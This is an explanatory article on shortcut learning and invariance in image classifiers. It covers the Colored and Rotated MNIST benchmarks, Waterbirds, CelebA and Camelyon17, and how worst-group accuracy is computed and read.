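# Training image classifiers to ignore colour and rotation with contrastive losses, and measuring accuracy on the worst group

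## Nuisance factors, shortcuts and what invariance means

An image classifier is a function, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Developers fit it to example pictures whose correct class, the *label*, they know. Pictures also differ in *nuisance factors*, which are properties that should not affect the predicted label, such as an object's colour, its angle or the scene behind it. If a nuisance factor is correlated with the label in the training pictures, a classifier can score well by using that factor instead of the object itself, and it then fails on pictures where the correlation does not hold. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. They call a classifier that does not respond to a nuisance factor *invariant* to it, though that word has several technical meanings, which sometimes conflict.

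The "should not" in the definition is a human judgement about the task. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) informally describes a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". For example, colour is a nuisance when reading a digit but good evidence of whether a tomato is ripe.

### How ordinary training finds the grass

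The usual example is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows how a commercial tagging service labelled photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top tags included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment about classifying cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. In the version in *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022), 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand.

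Suppose the training set holds 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 450 camels on sand and 50 camels on grass. The background is a *spurious attribute*, meaning a nuisance factor correlated with the label in the training data. Each combination of label and background is a *group*. A classifier that uses only the background gets 900 of the 1,000 pictures right, but it gets every cow on sand wrong, so its accuracy on its worst group is zero.

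Splitting the network into two parts helps explain why training arrives at such a rule. The *encoder* φ turns a picture x into a vector φ(x), the *embedding*. The *classifier head*, often a single linear layer, turns the embedding into one probability per class. The *cross-entropy* loss on one picture is −log p, where p is the probability the head gives to the correct class. The loss is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p falls towards zero. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), adjusts the encoder and head to minimise the average loss over the training pictures.

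The average loss does not distinguish predictions based on grass from those based on horns. A head that uses only the background, and gives probability 0.9 to the class that usually goes with it, has an average loss of 0.325 (in natural logarithms), against 0.693 for blind guessing. Learning this rule weakens the pull towards using the animal's shape. Each picture contributes a pull of 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. At the start, p is 0.5 for all 1,000 pictures, so the total pull is 500. Once the network has learned the background rule, the 900 pictures with the usual background contribute 0.1 each and the 100 exceptions contribute 0.9 each, for a total of 180. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how the loss on the majority eventually flattens out, leaving little gradient for the features that define the class, and the network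 overfits the few exceptions.

Longer training may not cure this, even though the animal's shape would bring the loss to zero. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, tested a linear model with 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples. One input equalled the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger and agreed with the label 90% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time in the test data. The remaining 298 inputs were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed under 40% on the test data.

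Their explanation is that, on separable data, gradient descent drifts towards the maximum-margin solution. Of the zero-error solutions, this is the one with the smallest weights that still put every example on the right side of the boundary by a fixed margin. A small weight on the large shortcut input classifies the 90% correctly, and small weights on many noise inputs are enough to memorise the rest. Together these weights are smaller than those of the rule that uses the exact input. The proof assumes that the shortcut is large in scale and the exceptions are few, so it shows that ERM can favour a shortcut over a perfect feature under those conditions, but not that it always does.

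LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a similar result for a nonlinear network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their model, the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, and a third input agrees with the label most of the time. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast, and the growth of this shortcut suppresses the real signal. Accuracy tends to 1 where the shortcut holds and to 0 where it fails. The theorem covers only the case in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, such as the one in ten of the cow example, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the signal as well, without forgetting the shortcut.

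Zhang and colleagues observed the effect directly in embeddings. They trained a small network on coloured digits, with five classes and five colours, and increased the share of training digits that had the colour assigned to their class. As that share rose, the embedding held more information about the colour and less about the digit, although the network's only task was to name the digit. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) examines the same concern in large general-purpose image collections and the foundation models that developers train on them.

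### Two ways in which the test can differ

An *environment* is a set of data collected or generated under one condition, such as one hospital, one rotation angle, or one strength of the link between colour and label. Training and test environments can differ in two ways that need different treatment.

In a *correlation shift* the same nuisance values occur in both, but their link to the label changes. Green goes with one class in training and with no class, or the opposite one, in the test. In an *unseen-value shift* the test contains nuisance values that never occurred in training, such as steeper angles or a new colour. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, who call the latter diversity shift, give each a measure between 0 and 1. Write p for the training distribution, q for the test distribution and z for a value of the nuisance. Then

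- unseen-value shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, taken over the values that occur in only one of the two sets;
- correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, taken over the values that occur in both.

If there are two classes and two equally common colours, and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the unseen-value shift is 0. If the training digits are instead rotated by up to 60 degrees and the test digits by 75 degrees or more, the correlation shift is 0 and the unseen-value shift is 1.

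A remedy for a correlation shift may not fix an unseen-value shift, and vice versa, because the training data lack different things in each case. Under a correlation shift, the data usually contain counterexamples, but only a few, such as the fifty cows on sand. A method can give these more weight, or compare environments in which the link between the nuisance factor and the label is weaker and stronger. Under an unseen-value shift, reweighting the existing pictures cannot produce a digit at 75 degrees. If the angle was never correlated with the label, there was no shortcut to remove, and the errors arise because the encoder maps unfamiliar pictures to unfamiliar places in the embedding space. Conversely, adding digits at many more angles leaves colour as predictive of the label as before.

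The benchmark results fit this account. Ye and colleagues compared ERM with fifteen methods designed for shifted data, on four datasets dominated by unseen values and three dominated by changed correlations. No method beat ERM consistently on both types. MMD, which matches the distribution of embeddings across environments, ranked above ERM on the unseen-value datasets and below it on the others. GroupDRO, which trains on the group with the highest loss, did the reverse. The ranking is based on the number of wins and losses against ERM, not their size, so it indicates where a method tends to help but gives little information about how much.

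Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found the same difference between colour and rotation on handwritten digits. When the link between colour and label changed at test time, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, reached 50.0% accuracy, compared with 30.9% for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When the test images were rotated by new angles, IRM scored 61.2% and ERM 61.9%.

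A classifier's error can more than double under an unseen-value shift. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Its error was 19.06% at camera locations seen in training and 41.04% at new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall. Real data often combine the two shifts. *DecAug* (2020) notes that in NICO, an image collection, both the contexts and their links to the classes change.

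### Three meanings of invariance

Y is the label, Z is the nuisance factor, E is the environment, and φ(X) is the embedding of a random picture X. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

*Full independence*, φ(X) ⊥ Z, requires embeddings of pictures with grass to have the same distribution as embeddings of pictures with sand. No classifier trained on the embeddings could then predict the background better than chance.

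*Independence given the label*, φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y, requires the distribution of embeddings within each class to be the same for every value of Z. Cows on grass must have the same distribution as cows on sand, and likewise for camels. In fairness research, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) applies this condition to predictions under the name equalized odds. A prediction may depend on the protected attribute only through the true outcome.

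*A shared best classifier*, Y ⊥ E | φ(X), concerns the step from embedding to label. Arjovsky and colleagues require a single classifier head to be optimal in every environment. For cross-entropy, this means that a given embedding must correspond to the same class probabilities everywhere. In their illustration, cows stand on grass 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. If camels are equally common and stand on grass 20% and 10% of the time, an embedding that holds only the background fails the test, because the probability of "cow" given grass is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. The best guess is "cow" in both, so the condition detects this shortcut only because cross-entropy scores probabilities rather than just the accuracy of the guess.

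An embedding that maps every picture to the same point satisfies all three conditions, provided the classes are equally common in each environment. Such an embedding can't tell the classes apart, so every practical method combines an invariance requirement with a classification loss.

### The 90% example

If an embedding of the 1,000 pictures reveals the label perfectly and holds nothing else, anyone who has it can read off "cow", guess "grass", and be right 90% of the time. Chance is 50%, because half of all the pictures show grass. The embedding is therefore not independent of the background, and training cannot make it independent while it still reveals the label perfectly. More generally, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* that when the label and the nuisance are dependent, an embedding that keeps all the information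 about the label and none about the nuisance may not exist. Here the label carries 1 bit of information, and an embedding fully independent of the background can keep at most 0.47 bits of it.

The loss in accuracy follows from a theorem in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019). Full independence forces the classifier to predict "cow" at the same rate r on both backgrounds. On grass, where 90% of the animals are cows, its error is at least 0.9 − r. On sand, where 10% are cows, its error is at least r − 0.1. The two errors sum to at least 0.8, and since the backgrounds are equally common, accuracy cannot exceed 60%. A classifier can reach that limit with r = 0.5 by labelling 200 of the cows on grass as camels and 200 of the camels on sand as cows. It then gets all the exceptions right and 400 typical pictures wrong, and it has to use the background to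 do so.

Requiring independence only given the label does not force this loss. The perfect embedding is constant among the cows and constant among the camels, so within each class it carries no information about the background. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) notes that this condition is compatible with perfect prediction, and also derives when it reduces predictive performance. If the rest of the input is unrelated to the nuisance once the label is fixed, and every combination of label and nuisance can occur, a predictor that meets the condition can do no better than the best predictor that ignores the nuisance. The loss is whatever the nuisance would have added to the prediction. Nothing is lost on a sharp photograph of a cow, but on a blurred one the grass would have helped if the picture was like those in training.

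The table applies the conditions to four possible embeddings. For the shared best classifier, it uses the 80% and 90% environments from the previous example. All the pictures are clear.

| What the embedding holds | Full independence | Independence given the label | Shared best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | yes | yes | yes |
| Background only | no | no | no |
| Animal only | no | yes | yes |
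| Animal and background | no | no | yes |

The condition in the last row, a shared best classifier, can hold on an embedding that still encodes the background in full, because the best head gives the background no weight. In practice, a head fitted to limited data may still use the background, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues showed.

### Choosing among them

Full independence can fail even when, in theory, it need not reduce accuracy. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input, x. In the training environment, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. In the test environment, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. An encoder that adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs makes the two distributions identical.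 But it also gives each class in one environment the same embeddings as the opposite class in the other. Any classifier that is right on a given embedding in one environment is therefore wrong on it in the other, and the two error rates always sum to 1. A simple rule on the raw input would make no errors in either environment. The encoder violates both of the other conditions.

Veitch and colleagues derive which condition to impose from the causal structure that links the nuisance to the label. If the label produces the features, as being a cow produces the look of a cow, the predictions of a model that ignores the nuisance are independent of the nuisance given the label. Those predictions are instead independent of the nuisance without conditioning on the label when the features produce the label and a hidden common cause links label and nuisance. Their example of this second case is predicting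 how many "helpful" votes a product review will get from its text, when the type of product affects both the votes and the tone. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and imposing the wrong one may discard more information than necessary.

Kaur and colleagues extend the argument and prove that no single fixed independence condition is valid for every type of shift. If the rotation angle is unrelated to the class, the representation can be made independent of it either fully or given the label, and full independence need not remove any label information. If colour depends on the label, only independence given the label is valid. They tested this on photographs of toys in which lighting was correlated with category. Accuracy in an unseen environment was 72.7% with a penalty enforcing full independence and 79.7% with a penalty enforcing independence given the label. Conditioning on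 the environment as well raised it to 85.4%, because each environment contained different toys.

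## Test sets in which colour or rotation shifts

Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are the standard small tests for shifts in colour and rotation. Both are based on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label reverses between training and test. In Rotated MNIST, the test digits are rotated by an angle that never occurred in training. A short program makes these changes, so anyone can work out in advance what score a given kind of classifier should get.

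### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test invariant risk minimisation. Their program treats each digit in four steps.

1. It assigns a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. It flips that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict both in training and in the test.
3. It sets a colour code equal to the final label, then flips the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other and 0.9 in the test.
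4. It colours the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the label on 90% of the pictures in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test set. By Ye and colleagues' measures, the correlation shift between the pooled training data and the test set is 0.75, and the unseen-value shift is 0.

A classifier that uses only colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, an average of 85%, but 10% of the time in the test environment. Shape gives no information about which labels the program flipped, so a classifier that ignores colour can be expected to do no better than recover the preliminary label, which matches the final label 75% of the time in every environment. Worst-group accuracy is also limited to 75%, since the flips are equally common in all four combinations of label and colour. The colour-only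 classifier has zero accuracy in two of those groups.

In the pooled training data, colour is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the pictures, while shape is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. Colour is more often right when the two conflict, so the most accurate rule on the training data follows colour on every picture. Adding shape does not improve that accuracy and only changes how confident the prediction should be. This makes Colored MNIST harsher than the cows-on-grass example, where the animal's shape was a perfect guide and the background an imperfect one.

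Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM that scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. No rule based on shape and colour should exceed 85% in training, so the network must also have memorised individual pictures. With greyscale digits instead, it scored 73.0% in the test. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) reports 14.0% for ERM in the same set-up and 71.0% for ERM trained on greyscale digits. In practice, a network given no colour information scores 71% to 73%, so a method that reaches this range has little left to gain.

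### Rotated MNIST

Rotated MNIST keeps all ten digits as separate classes and adds no label noise, so a classifier can reach close to 100% accuracy. It has six environments, in which the digits are rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees, and the angle does not predict the label. The experimenter trains on five angles, tests on the sixth, and repeats this until each angle has been used for testing once.

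With 30 degrees held out, the network trains on digits at 15 and 45 degrees, so it interpolates between them. With 0 degrees held out, the nearest training digits are at 15 degrees and there are none on the other side, so the network has to extrapolate. The nearest training angle is 15 degrees away in both cases. The unseen-value measure of Ye and colleagues also equals 1 in both, because it depends only on whether the angle is new, regardless of its position relative to the training angles.

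The version of Rotated MNIST in common use today comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a software suite that runs many training methods on seven image collections under equal conditions. Earlier work had rotated the same 1,000 digits to all six angles, so a network could train on a particular handwritten 4 at 15 degrees and be tested on the same 4 at 30 degrees. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data. They instead divided all 70,000 digits among the angles, giving each angle about 11,700 digits of its own.

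Scores from the two versions are not comparable. The oldest result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list, from 2015, is 82.5% at 0 degrees and 80.5% at 75 degrees. Their ERM baseline reached 95.6% and 96.7% at the same angles, and they give the larger training set as one likely reason. The older results are also less regular, since three of the earliest methods did nearly as badly at 45 degrees as at 0 and 75. The difference between interpolation and extrapolation does not explain this.

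### ERM's results, one environment at a time

DomainBed also holds out each Colored MNIST environment in turn, so the original test is only one of three. Dong and colleagues report the accuracy of ERM and 18 other methods in each. The table shows ERM, MMD, which matches embeddings, and ARM (adaptive risk minimisation), which adapts the classifier to the test pictures. MMD and ARM were chosen because their averages are almost equal.

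| Method | 90% environment held out | 80% held out | 10% held out | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| MMD | 69.0 | 70.4 | 50.6 | 63.3 |
| ARM | 84.9 | 76.8 | 27.9 | 63.2 |
| Ceiling if colour is ignored | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

ERM's average of 57.8% combines accuracy close to the ceiling in two environments with accuracy far below chance in the third. This difference comes from the training data. When the 90% environment is held out, the network trains on the 80% and 10% environments, where colour agrees with the label 45% of the time overall. When the 80% environment is held out, the figure is 50%. In both cases colour is nearly or entirely useless on the pooled data, so ERM learns shape, the best cue available. Colour is a shortcut in training only when the 10% environment is held out.

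The other two rows show how an average can mislead when comparing methods. MMD and ARM both beat ERM by more than five points on average. MMD's gain comes from scoring 50.6% in the hard environment, which is what guessing would give. ARM is slightly worse than ERM in the hard environment and gains only in the other two, where it exceeds 75% and so must be using colour. The 10% column is the first place to check whether a method ignores colour, and a score clearly above 75% in any column is evidence that the classifier uses it.

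The 28.7% depends on training settings, such as the learning rate, that Dong and colleagues chose by accuracy on data from the held-out environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report results with settings chosen on the training environments alone. ERM then scored 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%, and the last figure is the same as a colour-only classifier's.

On Rotated MNIST, Dong and colleagues report the following accuracies for ERM.

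| Angle held out | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM accuracy (%) | 95.3 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 97.8 |

The average here understates the error on extrapolation, because four of the six environments test interpolation. The error is about 1.2% at the four middle angles, but 4.7% at 0 degrees and 3.8% at 75 degrees, where the classifier must extrapolate. The choice of settings matters little. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found accuracies of 95.6% and 96.7% at the ends and about 99% between them when they chose settings on the training environments.

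Rotated MNIST also no longer separates methods. All 22 methods that Dong and colleagues compare average between 97.4% and 98.1%, so a score of 98.0% for a new method shows little more than that it does not reduce accuracy. Only the end angles leave room for improvement, and even they require the network to extrapolate by just 15 degrees.

### Versions that share a name

Many papers report results on "Colored MNIST" that are not directly comparable. The table lists ERM's accuracy in environments where the link between colour and label is reversed. It includes results from *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024), which changed the label noise.

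| Source | Set-up | ERM accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | DomainBed, settings chosen on training environments | 10.0 |
| Dong and colleagues | Original set-up | 14.0 |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Original set-up | 17.1 |
| Dong and colleagues | DomainBed, settings chosen on the held-out environment | 28.7 |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | DomainBed, settings chosen on the held-out environment | 30.0 |
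| Wong and colleagues | Label noise depends on the digit, and the mix of digits shifts | 51.1 |
| Wong and colleagues | Label noise depends on the digit | 53.8 |

Scores range from 10% to 54% across the rows, although the training method has the same name in each. Even the two set-ups with the original label noise differ in network and batch size as well as in the choice of settings. The original code trains a small fully connected network on all 25,000 pictures of an environment at once, while DomainBed trains a convolutional network on batches of at most 512. Dong and colleagues argue that small batches make it much harder for methods that compare environments to estimate how those environments differ.

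*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares four two-class versions of the dataset, including the original. One of the new versions has no label noise, so shape completely determines the label. A classifier can therefore reach 100% accuracy, and 75% would be a poor score. To build this version, the program draws a colour at random and then keeps or discards the picture. In training, it is more likely to keep pictures whose colour and label agree. Colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, as in the original. ERM and invariant risk minimisation performed about equally well on this version, but ERM did worse on the other three.

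In a third version, the colour indicates, with some error, whether the program flipped the label, instead of indicating the label itself. Colour alone then predicts nothing if the two classes are equally common, so training a classifier on colour alone would not reveal a problem. But colour combined with shape is a strong shortcut, because a classifier can read the digit, reverse its answer when the colour indicates a flip, and be right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training sets but 10% of the time in the test set. ERM's test error on this version was about 70%. The fourth version mixes this mechanism with the original one.

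To interpret an accuracy score, the reader needs to know the number of classes and how the test assigns colours. In the two-class set, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 10% means the classifier follows colour almost perfectly. Other versions keep all ten digits and give each its own colour. Guessing then gives 10%, and so does following the colour if the test colours are random. Zhang and colleagues used five classes and five colours, so guessing gives 20%.

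Testing on new colours or white digits replaces a correlation shift with an unseen-value shift. A network that has learned to answer 1 for red and 0 for green has no learned response to white, so its colour rule may not push it towards the wrong answer. A good score on white digits therefore shows that the network can recognise shapes when colour gives no guidance, but not that it ignores red and green when they are present. Testing that requires the training colours, with their link to the label broken or reversed.

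Papers name the environments differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use the probability of a colour flip, so their "0.1" is the environment in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. Dong and colleagues use the rate of agreement, so in their "10%" environment colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. In the 2020 version of the DomainBed paper, an appendix lists one environment as 0.3, although the results use 0.2.

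### Mistakes in building and reading the tests

Rotation can be treated as a nuisance only over a limited range of angles, because a 6 turned by 180 degrees is a 9. A classifier that treats all angles alike has to tell the two apart by details of handwriting, such as a straight stem. If it could not, it would get half of the 6s and 9s wrong. Those digits make up about a fifth of MNIST, so accuracy would fall by about ten points even if every other digit were right. Rotated MNIST avoids the problem by stopping at 75 degrees. A test set with a wider range should either drop one of the two digits or merge them into one class. Colored MNIST already merges them, because it has only two classes and both digits belong to the upper one (5 to 9). In a test set that shifts both colour and rotation, confusing 6 with 9 may therefore be harmless with two classes but a serious problem with ten.

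A developer who knows what will change can also solve these tests easily, without learning anything about the training method. Converting every picture to greyscale removes the colour shortcut, and rotating the training digits at random supplies the missing angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore rule out such prior knowledge on the digit sets and use no data augmentation there, although they use it on photographs. For someone who has to build a working classifier, however, removing a known nuisance directly is the first thing to try.

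An accuracy of 75% on Colored MNIST is a good result. The most common mistake is to think it mediocre, perhaps because ordinary classifiers get about 99% on MNIST. Even a method that scores 70% is within a few points of a network that never saw colour. A score well above 75% in the 10% environment would be more worrying, because a classifier can only reach it by using the reversed link between colour and label, which it could hardly have learned without access to test data.

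### Photographic and medical counterparts

Methods that improve accuracy greatly on digits have so far improved it only slightly on photographs. IDM, a method from Dong and colleagues that matches gradients and embeddings across environments, beat ERM by 14.2 points on Colored MNIST but by an average of only 0.7 points on the five photographic collections in DomainBed. The method of Wong and colleagues beat ERM by 21.3 points on their first digit set and by 0.5 points on the same five collections. For the photographs, however, they started every method from features already trained with ERM, which may have limited the differences. *Fishr* (2021), which introduces another method of this family, says the main drawback of Colored MNIST is that success on it only weakly guarantees success on real-world data.

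This comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how they relate to the label. A method that removes shortcuts has little to remove there. A better test needs photographs with a correlation shift. Two datasets have become standard for this, both in the form that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

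*Waterbirds* consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird or landbird, and the spurious attribute is whether the background is water or land. *CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities labelled blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is the person's annotated gender. The table gives the number of training pictures in each group.

| Dataset | Group | Training pictures |
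|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 |

Waterbirds closely resembles the cow example. The background matches the label in 95% of the pictures in each class, so a classifier that uses only the background scores 95% in training and gets all 56 waterbirds on land wrong. In CelebA, gender alone is a poor predictor of hair colour. Predicting "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right only 55% of the time, while predicting "not blond" for everyone would be right 85% of the time. Gender helps mainly when the hair colour in a picture is ambiguous. Because few men are blond, the classifier then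 tends to predict "not blond" for men, and so mislabels blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training set.

*Camelyon17* is a medical counterpart, described here in the version that Koh and colleagues (2021) prepared for the WILDS benchmark collection. It contains small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, each labelled by whether its centre contains tumour tissue. The slides come from five hospitals, whose stains and scanners give the tissue different colours. The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, the validation set 34,904 from a fourth, and the test set 85,054 from a fifth. Hospitals are the natural groups to compare. Because no training patches come from the test hospital, this is mainly an unseen-value shift, closer to digits in a new colour than to digits with reversed colours.

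The digit sets cannot fully replace these data. Each digit in Colored MNIST is entirely one of two colours, so a program can remove the colour without changing the shape. Backgrounds and stains vary continuously and overlap with the features the classifier needs. The digit sets also come with exact records of the nuisance, which a photograph collection may lack. Label noise in Colored MNIST makes shape less predictive of the label than colour, whereas people who label photographs usually look at the object itself. Ahuja and colleagues designed their version without label noise partly for this reason, because the link between the nuisance and the label in human-labelled collections often comes from which pictures were collected.

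*Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) tests one contrastive method on both Colored MNIST and Camelyon17. On each dataset, giving more weight to the term that penalises differences between environments lowered accuracy on validation data from the training environments and raised it on the held-out test data. The experimenters chose the final weight after looking at the test results, so the experiment does not show that a developer without test labels would find the right weight.

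## Measuring accuracy on the worst group

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Researchers report it because average accuracy depends mostly on a few large groups, and the shortcut usually works in those groups.

1. Choose the nuisance attributes to check and the values to distinguish in each, such as red and green, or angles in steps of 15 degrees.
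2. Cross the attributes with the labels. Two labels and two colours give four groups, and a second attribute with two values doubles that to eight.
3. Compute the accuracy in each group on test data.
4. Take the minimum.

Write n_g for the number of test examples in group g, c_g for the number of those that the classifier gets right, n for the size of the whole test set, and π_g for the group's share of the training data. Then

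- group accuracy: a_g = c_g / n_g
- worst-group accuracy: the smallest a_g over all groups
- average accuracy: Σ_g (n_g / n) a_g
- adjusted average accuracy: Σ_g π_g a_g

Most later papers follow Sagawa and colleagues, who formed the groups in this way and reported average and worst-group accuracy side by side. Their Waterbirds test set puts half of each class on each background, which makes the rare groups large enough to measure. But this mix of pictures differs from the training data, so they needed the adjusted average as well as the plain one. A classifier that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 50% on this test set, an adjusted average of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

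Accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted mean of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, the worst-group accuracy, and it equals that value when the mix contains only the worst group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest average accuracy that any change in the groups' proportions could produce, provided that the distribution of images within each group stays the same.

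### High averages with a failing group

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the test set and another 5%. If accuracy rises by one point in the large group and falls by ten points in the small one, average accuracy rises by 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points. At these shares, a one-point gain in the large group outweighs any loss under 19 points in the small one. Blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, so if a classifier went from labelling all of them correctly to labelling none correctly, its adjusted average accuracy would fall by less than a point.

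When Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM models on CelebA with a stronger penalty on large network weights, average test accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. On Waterbirds, the same change lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 95.7% and worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

More recently, in *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a contrastive method on images of birds and on medical images. One of their datasets, ISIC 2020, contains photographs of skin lesions. The label is whether the lesion is malignant, and the spurious attribute is whether a ruler is visible. The baseline is a logistic regression, a linear classifier, fitted to the embeddings of a pretrained encoder.

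| Dataset | Classifier | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Adjusted average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Baseline | 58.1 | 89.0 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds | SpurCon | 87.1 | 94.5 | 97.5 |
| ISIC 2020 | Baseline | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| ISIC 2020 | Baseline, rare groups weighted up | 58.6 | 74.8 | 74.4 |

On Waterbirds, the two classifiers' accuracy differs by 29 points on the worst group but by only 0.1 points on the adjusted average. On ISIC 2020, the baseline is right 98.2% of the time but gets every example in one group wrong.

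That zero may reflect the imbalance between the classes rather than reliance on rulers. Benign lesions greatly outnumber malignant ones, and a classifier that called every lesion benign would also score zero on its worst group, with or without rulers. Nadir and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It was 86.3% for the baseline and 83.5% for the weighted version. The baseline ranked lesions slightly better overall, which suggests that much of its failure came from where it put the cut-off between the classes. Comparing groups that share a label can separate the two problems. If accuracy is equally low for malignant lesions with and without a ruler, the cause is probably class imbalance. If it is low for only one of those groups, the ruler is probably affecting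 the predictions.

General accuracy is also a poor guide when choosing among existing models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. It measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures where the background and a nearby object are both spurious attributes for the type of car. Three of the models had ImageNet accuracies of 85.0%, 83.1% and 83.0%, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 73.6%, 86.4% and 31.2% respectively. In comparisons where only model size varied, larger models scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group. The loss was less consistent than the gain, as worst-group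 accuracy rose in 12 of these comparisons and fell in 13.

### The worst group and the worst environment

An environment is a mixture of groups, so its accuracy is an average over them. For example, a classifier that uses only colour scores 90% in one Colored MNIST environment because it classifies every example correctly when the colour matches the label and none correctly when the colour conflicts with it. In the worst environment it scores 10%, although its worst-group accuracy is zero. Worst-environment accuracy is therefore at least as high as accuracy on the worst group within that environment, and often much higher.

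A classifier's accuracy on examples whose colour matches the label, and on those whose colour conflicts with it, can sometimes be calculated from environment accuracies alone. Suppose a classifier scores 85% on fresh data where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 25% where it agrees 10% of the time. Let m be its accuracy on matching examples and c its accuracy on conflicting ones. Then 0.9m + 0.1c = 0.85 and 0.1m + 0.9c = 0.25, which gives m = 92.5% and c = 17.5%. This works for Colored MNIST because its environments contain the same kinds of picture and differ only in their proportions. The same classifier must be tested in both environments. Results tables usually report a different classifier for each held-out environment, so their columns cannot be combined in this way.

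On Rotated MNIST, each angle contains ten groups, one per digit. Dong and colleagues report 95.3% accuracy for ERM at 0 degrees. This is an average over the ten digits, so accuracy on at least one digit must be 95.3% or lower.

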